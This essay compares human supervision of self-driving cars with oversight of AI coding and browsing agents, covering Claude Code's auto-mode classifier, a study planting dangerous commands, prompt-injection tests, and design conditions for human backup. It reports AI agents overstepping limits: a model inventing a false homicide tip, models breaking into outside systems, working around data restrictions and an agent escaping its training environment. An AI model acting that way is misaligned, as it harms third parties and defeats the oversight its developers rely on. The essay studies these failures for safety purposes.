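In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which a second AI system reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. One of its reasons was that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. The company acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but took the high rate as a sign that many people were clicking by reflex.

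We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether people step in when it matters. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 permission prompts, 10 of them for harmful actions. At a 97% approval rate, the user approves 9,700 and refuses 300. The table gives three ways this could happen.

| Invented case | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| User catches every harmful action | 10 | 290 | 0 |
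| User catches one | 1 | 299 | 9 |
| User catches none | 0 | 300 | 10 |

The first user is an excellent supervisor and the last is useless, but both have the same approval rate. Harmful actions are so rare in this example that approving all ten instead of refusing them would raise the rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. To measure how many harmful actions people catch, researchers have to know which actions were harmful. They can plant harmful actions themselves, or work out afterwards which of the agent's proposals would have caused damage.

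Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that the same people are willing to disagree with the agent. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and a plan they reject may be safe, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe behavior either.

Many users had also stopped answering some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. This is good evidence that people found the prompts tiresome. The 97% figure also leaves out a lot of work that nobody approved step by step.

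### One dangerous command per session

The experiment with 1,053 people measured the catch rate directly. A research vendor recruited paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

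The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused.

A second check by a person would have added little. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and counting those the testers refused as well raises the total to 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so people and software seem to have found some of the same commands difficult.

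Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This fits the research on rare signals, though the drop may partly be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and so make up more of the later group. Tiredness can't explain why testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

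The setting may explain some of the low catch rate. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A programmer with access to a company's live database has more reason to read commands carefully. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, and people who know they are in a study usually try to do well. The catch rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match auto mode's.

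Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agents work longer without stopping. Among its business customers, programmers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. If the dangerous commands resembled those the software was designed to block, the test would have favoured auto mode. A repeat by independent researchers, using commands they chose themselves, would be more convincing.

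### How often auto mode is wrong

The 89% means little without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At these rates, in the invented example of 10,000 prompts with 10 harmful ones, auto mode would stop about 9 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. People who caught harmful actions as often as the testers did, and approved 97% of all prompts, would stop one or two harmful actions and nearly 300 harmless ones. This comparison is rough because it combines figures from different versions and different users.

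The earlier version of auto mode did less well on real mistakes. It missed 17%, or about nine, of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The sample is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in real work and someone has to record it.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in ordinary use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

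This comparison points in the same direction as the experiment, but it is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only the sessions that safety systems picked out for review. If those systems picked out harmless sessions more often in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. That is a large improvement for someone who approves almost everything, but Anthropic itself says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

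### Did Anthropic skip a level?

The user still has some role in auto mode. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without approval. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each one. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews anything the first one blocked. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action it should block.

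In one case within the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch. After a block, Claude normally looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve its actions.

That last step is a handoff. Under manual approval, the user checks the work as it happens, while auto mode lets them do something else until the system calls them back. Anthropic has therefore moved the user towards being a fallback-ready user, the role that Google and Ford wanted to avoid. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is still a level 4 approver, but answers far fewer questions.

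Suppose the commuter gives Claude Code a long task and goes to a meeting. When she comes back, the classifier has blocked three actions in a row and the next one needs her approval. She has to work out what the agent has done, why the classifier blocked those actions and whether the new one is any safer. Unlike a driver, she can take an hour to decide, because the agent stays paused until she responds. But she may approve the action at once to get the work moving again.

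Some companies run Claude Code unattended. Since there is no user to ask, the process ends when it reaches the limit on blocked actions. This comes closer to skipping a level, because the system doesn't depend on a person to respond. But it falls short of a Level 4 car's minimal risk condition, since stopping halfway through a job isn't always safe.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is hard to reconcile with its own experiment, in which people missed most of the dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if the user reviews only a few changes and knows that each one matters, but the experiment didn't test that.

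Users can also say better than a classifier what they have agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. When a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. They could say which they meant without being good at spotting dangerous commands, but someone has to ask them before the deletion.

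### Watching and taking over at OpenAI

Like drivers of partly automated cars, users of OpenAI's Operator had to supervise the system and take over when prompted. Operator, released in January 2025, was an agent that used a web browser to do tasks such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. It prompted the user to take over the browser to enter passwords or payment details, and to confirm significant actions such as placing an order. On sensitive sites such as e-mail, OpenAI required the user to watch the agent work, and Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT agent, released that July, also required active supervision for some tasks.

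Taking over from Operator is much easier than taking over a car. The agent can tell that a login page needs a password, and the user doesn't have to hurry and only has to type something they already know. A high rate of successful takeovers would therefore be weak evidence that the same user could recover a task that had gone wrong.

Watching is harder, because the user has to notice a mistake that the agent hasn't reported. Pausing the agent when the user leaves is a sensible default, but checking for the user confirms only that someone is present and active. Ford's camera classed the San Antonio driver as attentive just before he hit a stationary car, and a browser has even less information about what its user is thinking.

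OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a mode that automates approvals, called Auto-review. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared it with auto mode at Anthropic's request. The testers hid malicious instructions in content that the agents read, using 72 scenarios and running each one ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change the comparison. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Claude's perfect score. The test included no human reviewers, so we can't tell from it whether people would have caught the attacks.

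### A false tip that went unnoticed for two months

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an automated test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com suggesting that it might have information about a case.

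Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to the department and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, or on 8 October, according to Anthropic's report. The department called the delay "unacceptable". It had not noticed the tip either. Officers searching the website's records found it marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

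There is no sign in these accounts that a person saw the form before the model submitted it. The case is therefore an example of a test where no one was there to step in and nothing prompted the agent to ask, rather than of a supervisor approving something by reflex. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A person who read the message would probably have recognised it as an invented witness statement, but it is less certain that they would have read it, given how the testers handled their prompts.

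Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case along with others in which Claude ran commands on outside servers or worked around restrictions on data. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems true of the tip, partly because it was marked as spam. Submitting a form is hard to undo, so a person who found the tip an hour later could only have warned the police, as Anthropic eventually did.

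Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every one of these actions in its own tests, according to Bot Mutiny. That is useful, but the company already knew what those cases looked like. Planting actions of a kind the tools' designers hadn't seen would be a better test, for the same reason that it is a better test of people.

The volume of work also limits what people can find when they review it later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The company found three after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). In August, while gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluation group, it came across relevant transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

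Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. If a person spent one minute on each, that would take about 153,000 hours, or roughly 77 years of full-time work. People can investigate the few cases such a search turns up, but they depend on software to find them.

After learning of the police tip and the other cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It says access will stay off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

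## Where does the comparison between cars and general AI hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for attention, because people stop watching a reliable system whether it drives a car or writes code. It fails for the handoff itself, which can be easier with general AI than on a motorway because much AI work can wait for a person. The handoff can also be harder, because a licensed driver can drive, while the supervisor of a general AI may be unable to do the AI's work or even judge it.

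The argument from cars to AI rests on five premises:

1. The more reliable a system is, the less attention its human backup pays.
2. The system still needs that person from time to time.
3. A person who has stopped paying attention often can't step in well enough or soon enough.
4. Serious harm can follow when nobody steps in.
5. Developers can build a system that stays safe without the person.

If all five hold, developers should skip the levels that rely on a human backup, as Google did with cars. The first four show only that those levels are dangerous. Someone who accepts the first four but doubts the fifth has more reason to stop than to skip ahead.

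### Fading attention and missing requests

The first premise carries over well. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start, much as Mackworth's observers missed more signals the longer they watched. *Defining AI-Native Systems* gives the example of an AI scheduler that allocates jobs in a large computer system. The scheduler handles ordinary days so well that engineers stop checking it. As the workload changes, its decisions slowly get worse, but the engineers don't notice until an outage, when the problem is hardest to fix.

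For this reason the paper calls Level 2 the worst arrangement. It describes a supervisor whose vigilance decays "exactly as the automation's competence grows". The evidence doesn't support "exactly", since none of the driving or medical studies measured vigilance and the automation's competence together.

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, compares language models with self-driving cars in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argues that a language model choosing a word and a car choosing a steering input both make statistical guesses, and that neither can tell whether a guess is good enough to act on. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn, predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, and stopped in the middle of the junction. The other car, going too fast to turn, hit it. Stopping is normally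 the safe choice for a car that is unsure, but here it was the worst option.

Cummings's view of language models is now too pessimistic. Claude Code, for example, often stops to ask for clarification. But it may not ask at the right moments, and according to *Defining AI-Native Systems*, it is harder for a system to assess its own competence than to do the task. At level 3 of Mirsky's scale, the agent decides when to give control back, and if its judgement has failed on the task, it may fail on that decision too.

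A Level 3 car has the same weakness, but its manufacturer can at least give it a list of conditions to check, such as rain or missing lane markings. It's hard to write a similar list for an agent that researches the economy. An agent whose developers rewarded it for finishing tasks may also have learned to carry on when it should ask.

### When there is time to wait

Time matters less for most AI agents than for cars, which weakens the third premise. If the commuter's research agent has a problem while she is in a meeting, it can wait until she is back and has read the file. An agent that is due to change a database overnight can ask for permission that afternoon. If she approves a bad edit to a document, she can restore the previous version, whereas a driver can't undo a swerve into an occupied lane. The vigilance research therefore applies to office work much better than the takeover times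 from driving simulators do.

Some work can't wait, such as defending a network during an attack, and some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email. Pausing can also cause problems. Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had stopped after losing contact with their operations centre. Similarly, a company that relies on agents to process orders and pay staff could be unable to do either if all the agents paused at once.

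The fourth premise also needs adjusting. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the harm from a software failure is "almost unbounded". A mistake in code could leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people, whereas a car crash hurts those nearby. He made an exception for casual programming, where little depends on the result.

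Scale also affects the comparison. Patel suggested that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and that an agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make one much sooner. A company running 1,000 agents, each doing one person's work, would see such a mistake about every two and a half days. Most software failures do less damage than a crash, but a few could do far more.

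### A supervisor with nothing to take over with

A driver supervises one car, while one person may run many agents. Suppose the commuter has 20, and each asks her one question an hour. If she needs five minutes to understand each problem, she needs 100 minutes to understand one hour's questions. To keep up, she would have to answer each one in three minutes and do nothing else.

An agent's mistakes can also look like good work. A driver may see or feel a car drift out of its lane, but a report with an invented figure reads as smoothly as a correct one. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people are more likely to trust a wrong answer from a system that is usually right.

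How much a supervisor can do about a mistake depends on the task. A programmer who approves a ten-line script could have written it herself, so she can take over as a driver can. In other cases, a person who can't do the work can still reject it. A mathematician may be able to check a proof she couldn't find, either line by line or with proof-checking software. For code, *Defining AI-Native Systems* points out that programmers have cheap, reliable ways to test new work, which carmakers never fully had for driving.

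For other tasks, the person can neither redo the AI's work nor wait to see the result. Suppose an AI that is better than any economist recommends a policy whose effects will take ten years to appear. A longer warning wouldn't help a finance minister judge it. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that this could become the norm, with people no longer understanding finance, politics or science.

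The driving experiments don't show how supervisors would cope with work beyond human ability, because the participants all knew how to drive. The third premise is therefore weaker for routine AI work than for cars, and stronger for work that no human can do.

### The missing safe state

The fifth premise is the hardest to apply to general AI. A Level 4 car must stay within set operating conditions and can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. *Defining AI-Native Systems* credits these limits, along with testing and fallbacks, for the arrival of driverless cars, and says better driving software was not enough by itself. It proposes a similar design for software that rewrites its own code. People set the purpose and limits, and the system keeps a tested conventional program to fall back on, so it should perform no worse than that program.

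This design is convincing for a database with one job. But a general AI agent has no fixed operating conditions, because people want to use it for almost anything. It might fill in a tax form in the morning and control laboratory equipment in the afternoon, and a safe stop is different for each task. A developer could make the agent resemble a Level 4 car by restricting it to one project, testing everything it produces and cutting off its access to anything else, but the agent would then no longer be general.

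Patel raised the more hopeful possibility that putting a general model to work in a new field would be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Much of the decade spent on self-driving went into teaching cars to perceive the world and respond sensibly to surprises, and today's general models already have much of that ability. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of it the models provide without extra work. They have improved greatly since that conversation, which supports Patel's view. But an agent skilled in a new field may still have no safe way to stop there.

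People who accept that human backup is weak have drawn three different conclusions from it, and they disagree largely about this fifth premise.

### Going straight to AI that needs no backup

The case for skipping ahead is strongest where the person adds almost nothing, as Anthropic's testers would have if they had worked alongside auto mode. Keeping such a person can do harm, because managers and regulators may rely on a safeguard that barely works. Waymo removed the driver, and its cars have been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

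Some people in the AI industry would extend this reasoning to decisions about society. On 25 November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. Authority would pass from people to the AI, the reverse of the handoff in a car. Supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer, people should drive far less, if at all.

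Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. According to Castro, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

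Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will, and Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

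Amodei would therefore drop the human backup for some tasks but keep it for government. Wang and Altman also oppose handing society over to AI, so the two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. Slogans about human control leave open which tasks need a person, and the two sides could still disagree about that.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* makes a similar distinction, noting that even a Level 5 car does not choose its destination. The distinction is clear enough in a taxi, where the passenger gives an address and can see whether the car has arrived. It is harder to maintain when an AI also advises people on where to go.

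*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most serious reason to doubt that the distinction will hold. It argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. If AI replaces people one task at a time, that need disappears, and people could lose their influence without deciding to give it up. Replacing taxi drivers alone wouldn't cause this loss, so a good safety record for driverless cars can't rule out that general AI would.

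The statistical argument is also weaker outside transport. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers over millions of miles, but a task like running a government can't be repeated often enough to measure how often it fails.

Others expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, rejects what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline people. He told a Harvard audience that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not necessarily because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who spoke this way and feared even more that everyone might die. Ford's abandoned promise of a driverless car is a reason to be wary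 of such certainty.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. At the first step of their five-step scale, an AI model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the output determines which of several paths written by a programmer the program follows. At the third, it determines which tools the program uses and how. At the fourth, it also determines which step comes next and whether the program continues. At the fifth, the model creates and runs new code.

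At the first four steps, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, they no longer control this, and the agent can open security holes they did not foresee and might override human control. Mitchell and colleagues examined how autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy and safety. They found that risks to people grow with autonomy, and they saw no clear benefit in the final step. They add that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it.

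In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence that a human check can prevent a catastrophe. But these people had other warning systems to consult, unlike a driver looking up from a book. The example supports keeping a well-equipped human backup, but it doesn't show that any human backup will do.

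The main difficulty with stopping at "semi-autonomous" agents, which Mitchell and colleagues prefer because they leave people some control, is that these include the middle levels, where the human backup is weakest. An agent at their fourth level already decides what to do, when and how, using functions that people have provided. Google's commuters had full authority to take the wheel, but one still fell asleep. The case for stopping at a lower level is stronger, because the person does enough of the work there to stay attentive.

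It is also hard to say where full autonomy begins. Coding agents already write and run new code, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on whether their limits hold. Lassiter and Bent wrote in September 2026 that no fully autonomous agents were yet in operation. But that month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped the isolated environment where the company was training it.

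In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down instead. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

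Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, replies by comparing the situation to a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's earlier proposal to mean slowing to 50 km/h, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison leaves out Amodei's worry that other drivers would keep going. But Häggström is right that the promise is small, and a fixed wait can end before anyone has learned whether it is safe to continue.

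In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ask AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Companies would stop at each limit until they had demonstrated sufficient safeguards. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they argue that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares our aims, if it were far beyond our understanding.

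*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

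That criticism is fair for now, but a limit that rises with evidence would still be a limit if someone outside the company judged the evidence. A deeper problem is that OpenAI's condition concerns the people who monitor the model, and perplexity measures only the model. Two teams could supervise the same model and catch very different shares of its mistakes. Testing whether people can still monitor a model would require planting mistakes and counting how many those people catch, as Anthropic did with its testers.

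### Keeping the middle levels and redesigning them

Cummings belongs in this third group. She opposes banning or even pausing AI, and wants regulators to define operating boundaries for systems that use it. She would also make Level 2 stricter. In George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot* (2023), she says that no car with driver assistance should let people take their hands off the wheel, because doing so "promotes you into complacency".

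The Volvo experiment casts doubt on that remedy, since keeping hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Boundaries are more promising, because the UN rule's limits and automatic stop made Level 3 depend less on the driver.

The strongest argument for redesign is that "human backup" covers many different jobs, and people do some of them much better than others. Karpathy said of driverless cars that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight. He was right that people are still involved, though he admitted that he didn't know how Waymo works. Waymo's remote staff advise the cars without driving them, and answering a car's questions doesn't require them to watch for rare failures. AI developers have more freedom to design such jobs than carmakers do, because so much of their systems' work can wait for a person.

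Competition could undo a good redesign. Mercedes and BMW restricted Level 3 so tightly that few people wanted to pay for it, and customers may likewise prefer an agent that rarely stops for review. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competitive pressure throughout society, with those who keep people involved losing out to those who don't. Regulation could reduce the pressure by holding every developer to the same rules.

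A redesigned backup couldn't enable the finance minister to judge the economist's advice. For that kind of work, it needs some other reliable way to check the AI. Otherwise, the person is approving advice on trust.

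## What would make a human backup workable for general AI?

A human backup would be workable if the AI could tell when it needed help and a capable person had time to give it. That comes down to six conditions that a developer or a customer can check:

1. The system detects when it has reached its limits.
2. The person gets enough time to understand the problem and act.
3. If nobody answers, the system does something safe.
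4. The person is competent and stays in practice.
5. The system doesn't send more requests than the person can handle.
6. Someone tests the arrangement with planted failures.

The six conditions have to be checked separately for each kind of task. An agent might meet all of them when it sorts a company's post but fail most of them when it controls laboratory equipment.

### Deciding when to ask

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes two ways for an agent to hand a decision to a person. At a checkpoint, the agent always stops at the same step. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop, for example because its confidence in an answer has fallen below a threshold or its inputs contradict each other. Escalation interrupts people less, but it works only if the agent recognises its own limits, whereas a checkpoint stops the agent even when it is confidently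 wrong.

One public organisation uses a system that reads incoming documents, decides which department should handle each one and emails it there. The designers considered having an expert confirm every decision, but dropped that checkpoint as the system became more accurate. Now only low-confidence items go to an expert.

Safin and Balta give no error rates, so it is unclear how many documents the system misdirects with high confidence. Nobody reviews these documents before they go out. The organisation could estimate the number by also sending an expert a random sample of the confident decisions. If the expert found no mistakes in a sample of 300, the error rate among confident decisions would probably be below 1%.

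Developers can also build limits into the tools an agent uses, a practice Safin and Balta call tool fencing. A tool for updating records might block changes to certain fields, whatever the agent tries. This protects against an agent that fails to ask a human, but only where the developer foresaw the danger.

### Time to answer, and a safe default

Many agents can wait for an answer, as long as waiting does no damage. Safin and Balta's "write staging" is one way to arrange this. The agent writes its changes to a draft, and they take effect only when someone commits them. If the draft is wrong, the reviewer discards it. If nobody answers, the official record stays as it was, so write staging gives the person both time and a safe default.

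Staging requires a database that can hold provisional changes, or a separate layer that holds them but adds some delay. Safin and Balta did not use staging in the document system and report no measurements of how well it works. The reasoning is sound for records, but a reviewer can still commit a bad draft. Staging also doesn't help when delay is harmful, as when a bank has to stop a fraud. In such cases the developer needs a different default, such as a temporary hold on a payment that a person can lift later.

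How much time is enough depends on the task. UN Regulation 157 gives drivers at least ten seconds in most cases, but a newer draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify their choice, according to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a December 2025 call for evidence from Britain's Department for Transport. An AI developer could justify a time limit by measuring how long reviewers take to understand realistic problems and allowing enough time for the slowest.

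### Approval doesn't make an action reversible

Who approved an action doesn't affect whether it can be undone. A payment that a manager authorised is as hard to recover as one that an agent made alone. Safin and Balta therefore treat reversibility as part of an agent's "agency" (what it can perceive and affect) rather than its autonomy (how much it does without a person). At level 4 of their five-level agency scale, the agent can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. At level 5, it can also make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

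An undo still helps if the person spots the problem after the AI has acted, whereas approval helps only if they spot it beforehand, which Anthropic's testers did for 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

But reversibility can be hard to judge. Safin and Balta class the document system's emails as reversible because a recipient in the wrong department can correct the mistake. That is true of a misdirected receipt, but if the document contains someone's medical details, the wrong person will already have read them by the time the mistake is corrected.

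An agent's actions can also become harder or impossible to reverse over time. An engineer who notices within a minute that an agent has corrupted a dataset can restore the old version. After a week, they may also have to trace every report that colleagues have based on the bad data. The usefulness of an undo function therefore depends on how quickly monitoring alerts someone to the error.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

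In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil to decide how much autonomy to allow an agent. Reviewers rate each system on two five-step scales, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what it may do (A1 to A5). They rate capability first, and that rating sets the highest permission they can grant. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the developers have to redesign the system.

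The company has kept two systems one step below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue that goal unsupervised (C4), but a person monitors it and approves consequential actions (A3), because a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3) but is only allowed to give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

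This separation lets a company adopt a better model without automatically giving the agent more freedom, and withdraw permission without reassessing the technology. But Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the people in either arrangement caught a mistake. They nickname A3 "eyes on" and expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. A highly capable agent at A3 would seldom be wrong, so its supervisor would have the same trouble staying vigilant as a Level 2 driver. Restricting what the agent can do alone doesn't make its supervisor more attentive.

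Another option is to restrict what the agent can access, so that it needs less supervision. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings for staff. It can run almost unattended because it can't alter any official record. A mistaken briefing could still mislead its readers, but they have a chance to check it before they act.

### How many agents can one person serve?

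Suppose the commuter is responsible for 20 agents at work. Each asks for help six times an hour, and she needs two minutes per answer. That makes 120 requests an hour and 240 minutes of work, but she has only 60 minutes. The most she can serve is five:

*agents per person = 60 ÷ (requests per agent per hour × minutes per answer) = 60 ÷ (6 × 2) = 5*

Even five is too many in practice, because it leaves her no slack. She could keep up only if a request arrived exactly every two minutes. Real requests would sometimes come in clusters and sometimes leave her idle, and she can't use the idle minutes to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. A standard queueing model gives the average time a request waits before she starts on it:

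*average wait = minutes per answer × b ÷ (1 − b)*

Here *b* is the share of her time spent answering. In the model, requests arrive at random, answers take two minutes on average but vary in length, and agents keep sending requests at the same rate while they wait.

| Agents | Share of her time spent answering | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 1.3 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 8 minutes |
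| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit |

If the agents stopped work while they waited, the queue could never be longer than the number of agents, but they would get less done.

If five people shared the work of serving all 20 agents, each would be as busy as one person with four, but the average wait would fall from eight minutes to about one, because a request has to wait only when all five are occupied. However, whoever answers may know nothing about that agent's task. If this raised the time per answer from two minutes to three, the requests would take 360 minutes of work an hour, more than the 300 that five people can provide. A shared pool also helps little when one fault affects every agent at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars.

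These numbers are invented, but a company could get real ones from its own records. It should then limit how many agents run at once. Limiting how many questions each agent may ask would be riskier, since an agent that reached its limit might carry on without asking.

Overload can also be hard to see, because a rushed reviewer may still answer every request. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, quotes Ben Green, a professor there, as saying that the people who review Gmail account bans "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through. If the commuter tried to serve all 20 agents, she would have 30 seconds for each question, though each needs two minutes.

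### Practice and planted failures

To keep people competent, a company could reserve some tasks for them to do without the AI, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skills fade over a few months, so nobody has a well-founded figure for how much practice is enough. Cars lack such a figure too, and the Department for Transport asked in its call for evidence whether people in self-driving cars need special training and how often they should repeat it. Practice would not help with work that no human can judge.

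Testers can check several of the conditions by planting failures. They can give the agent a task it can't do and see whether it asks for help, or leave its request for help unanswered and see what it does. To test the human backup, they can plant harmful proposals, as Anthropic did and as Hsu and colleagues suggest for banks.

As with takeovers, a small test can't rule out rare misses. A reviewer would have to catch about 300 planted failures in a row to show that they miss fewer than 1%. At five a week, that would take one reviewer more than a year, though a team could pool its results.

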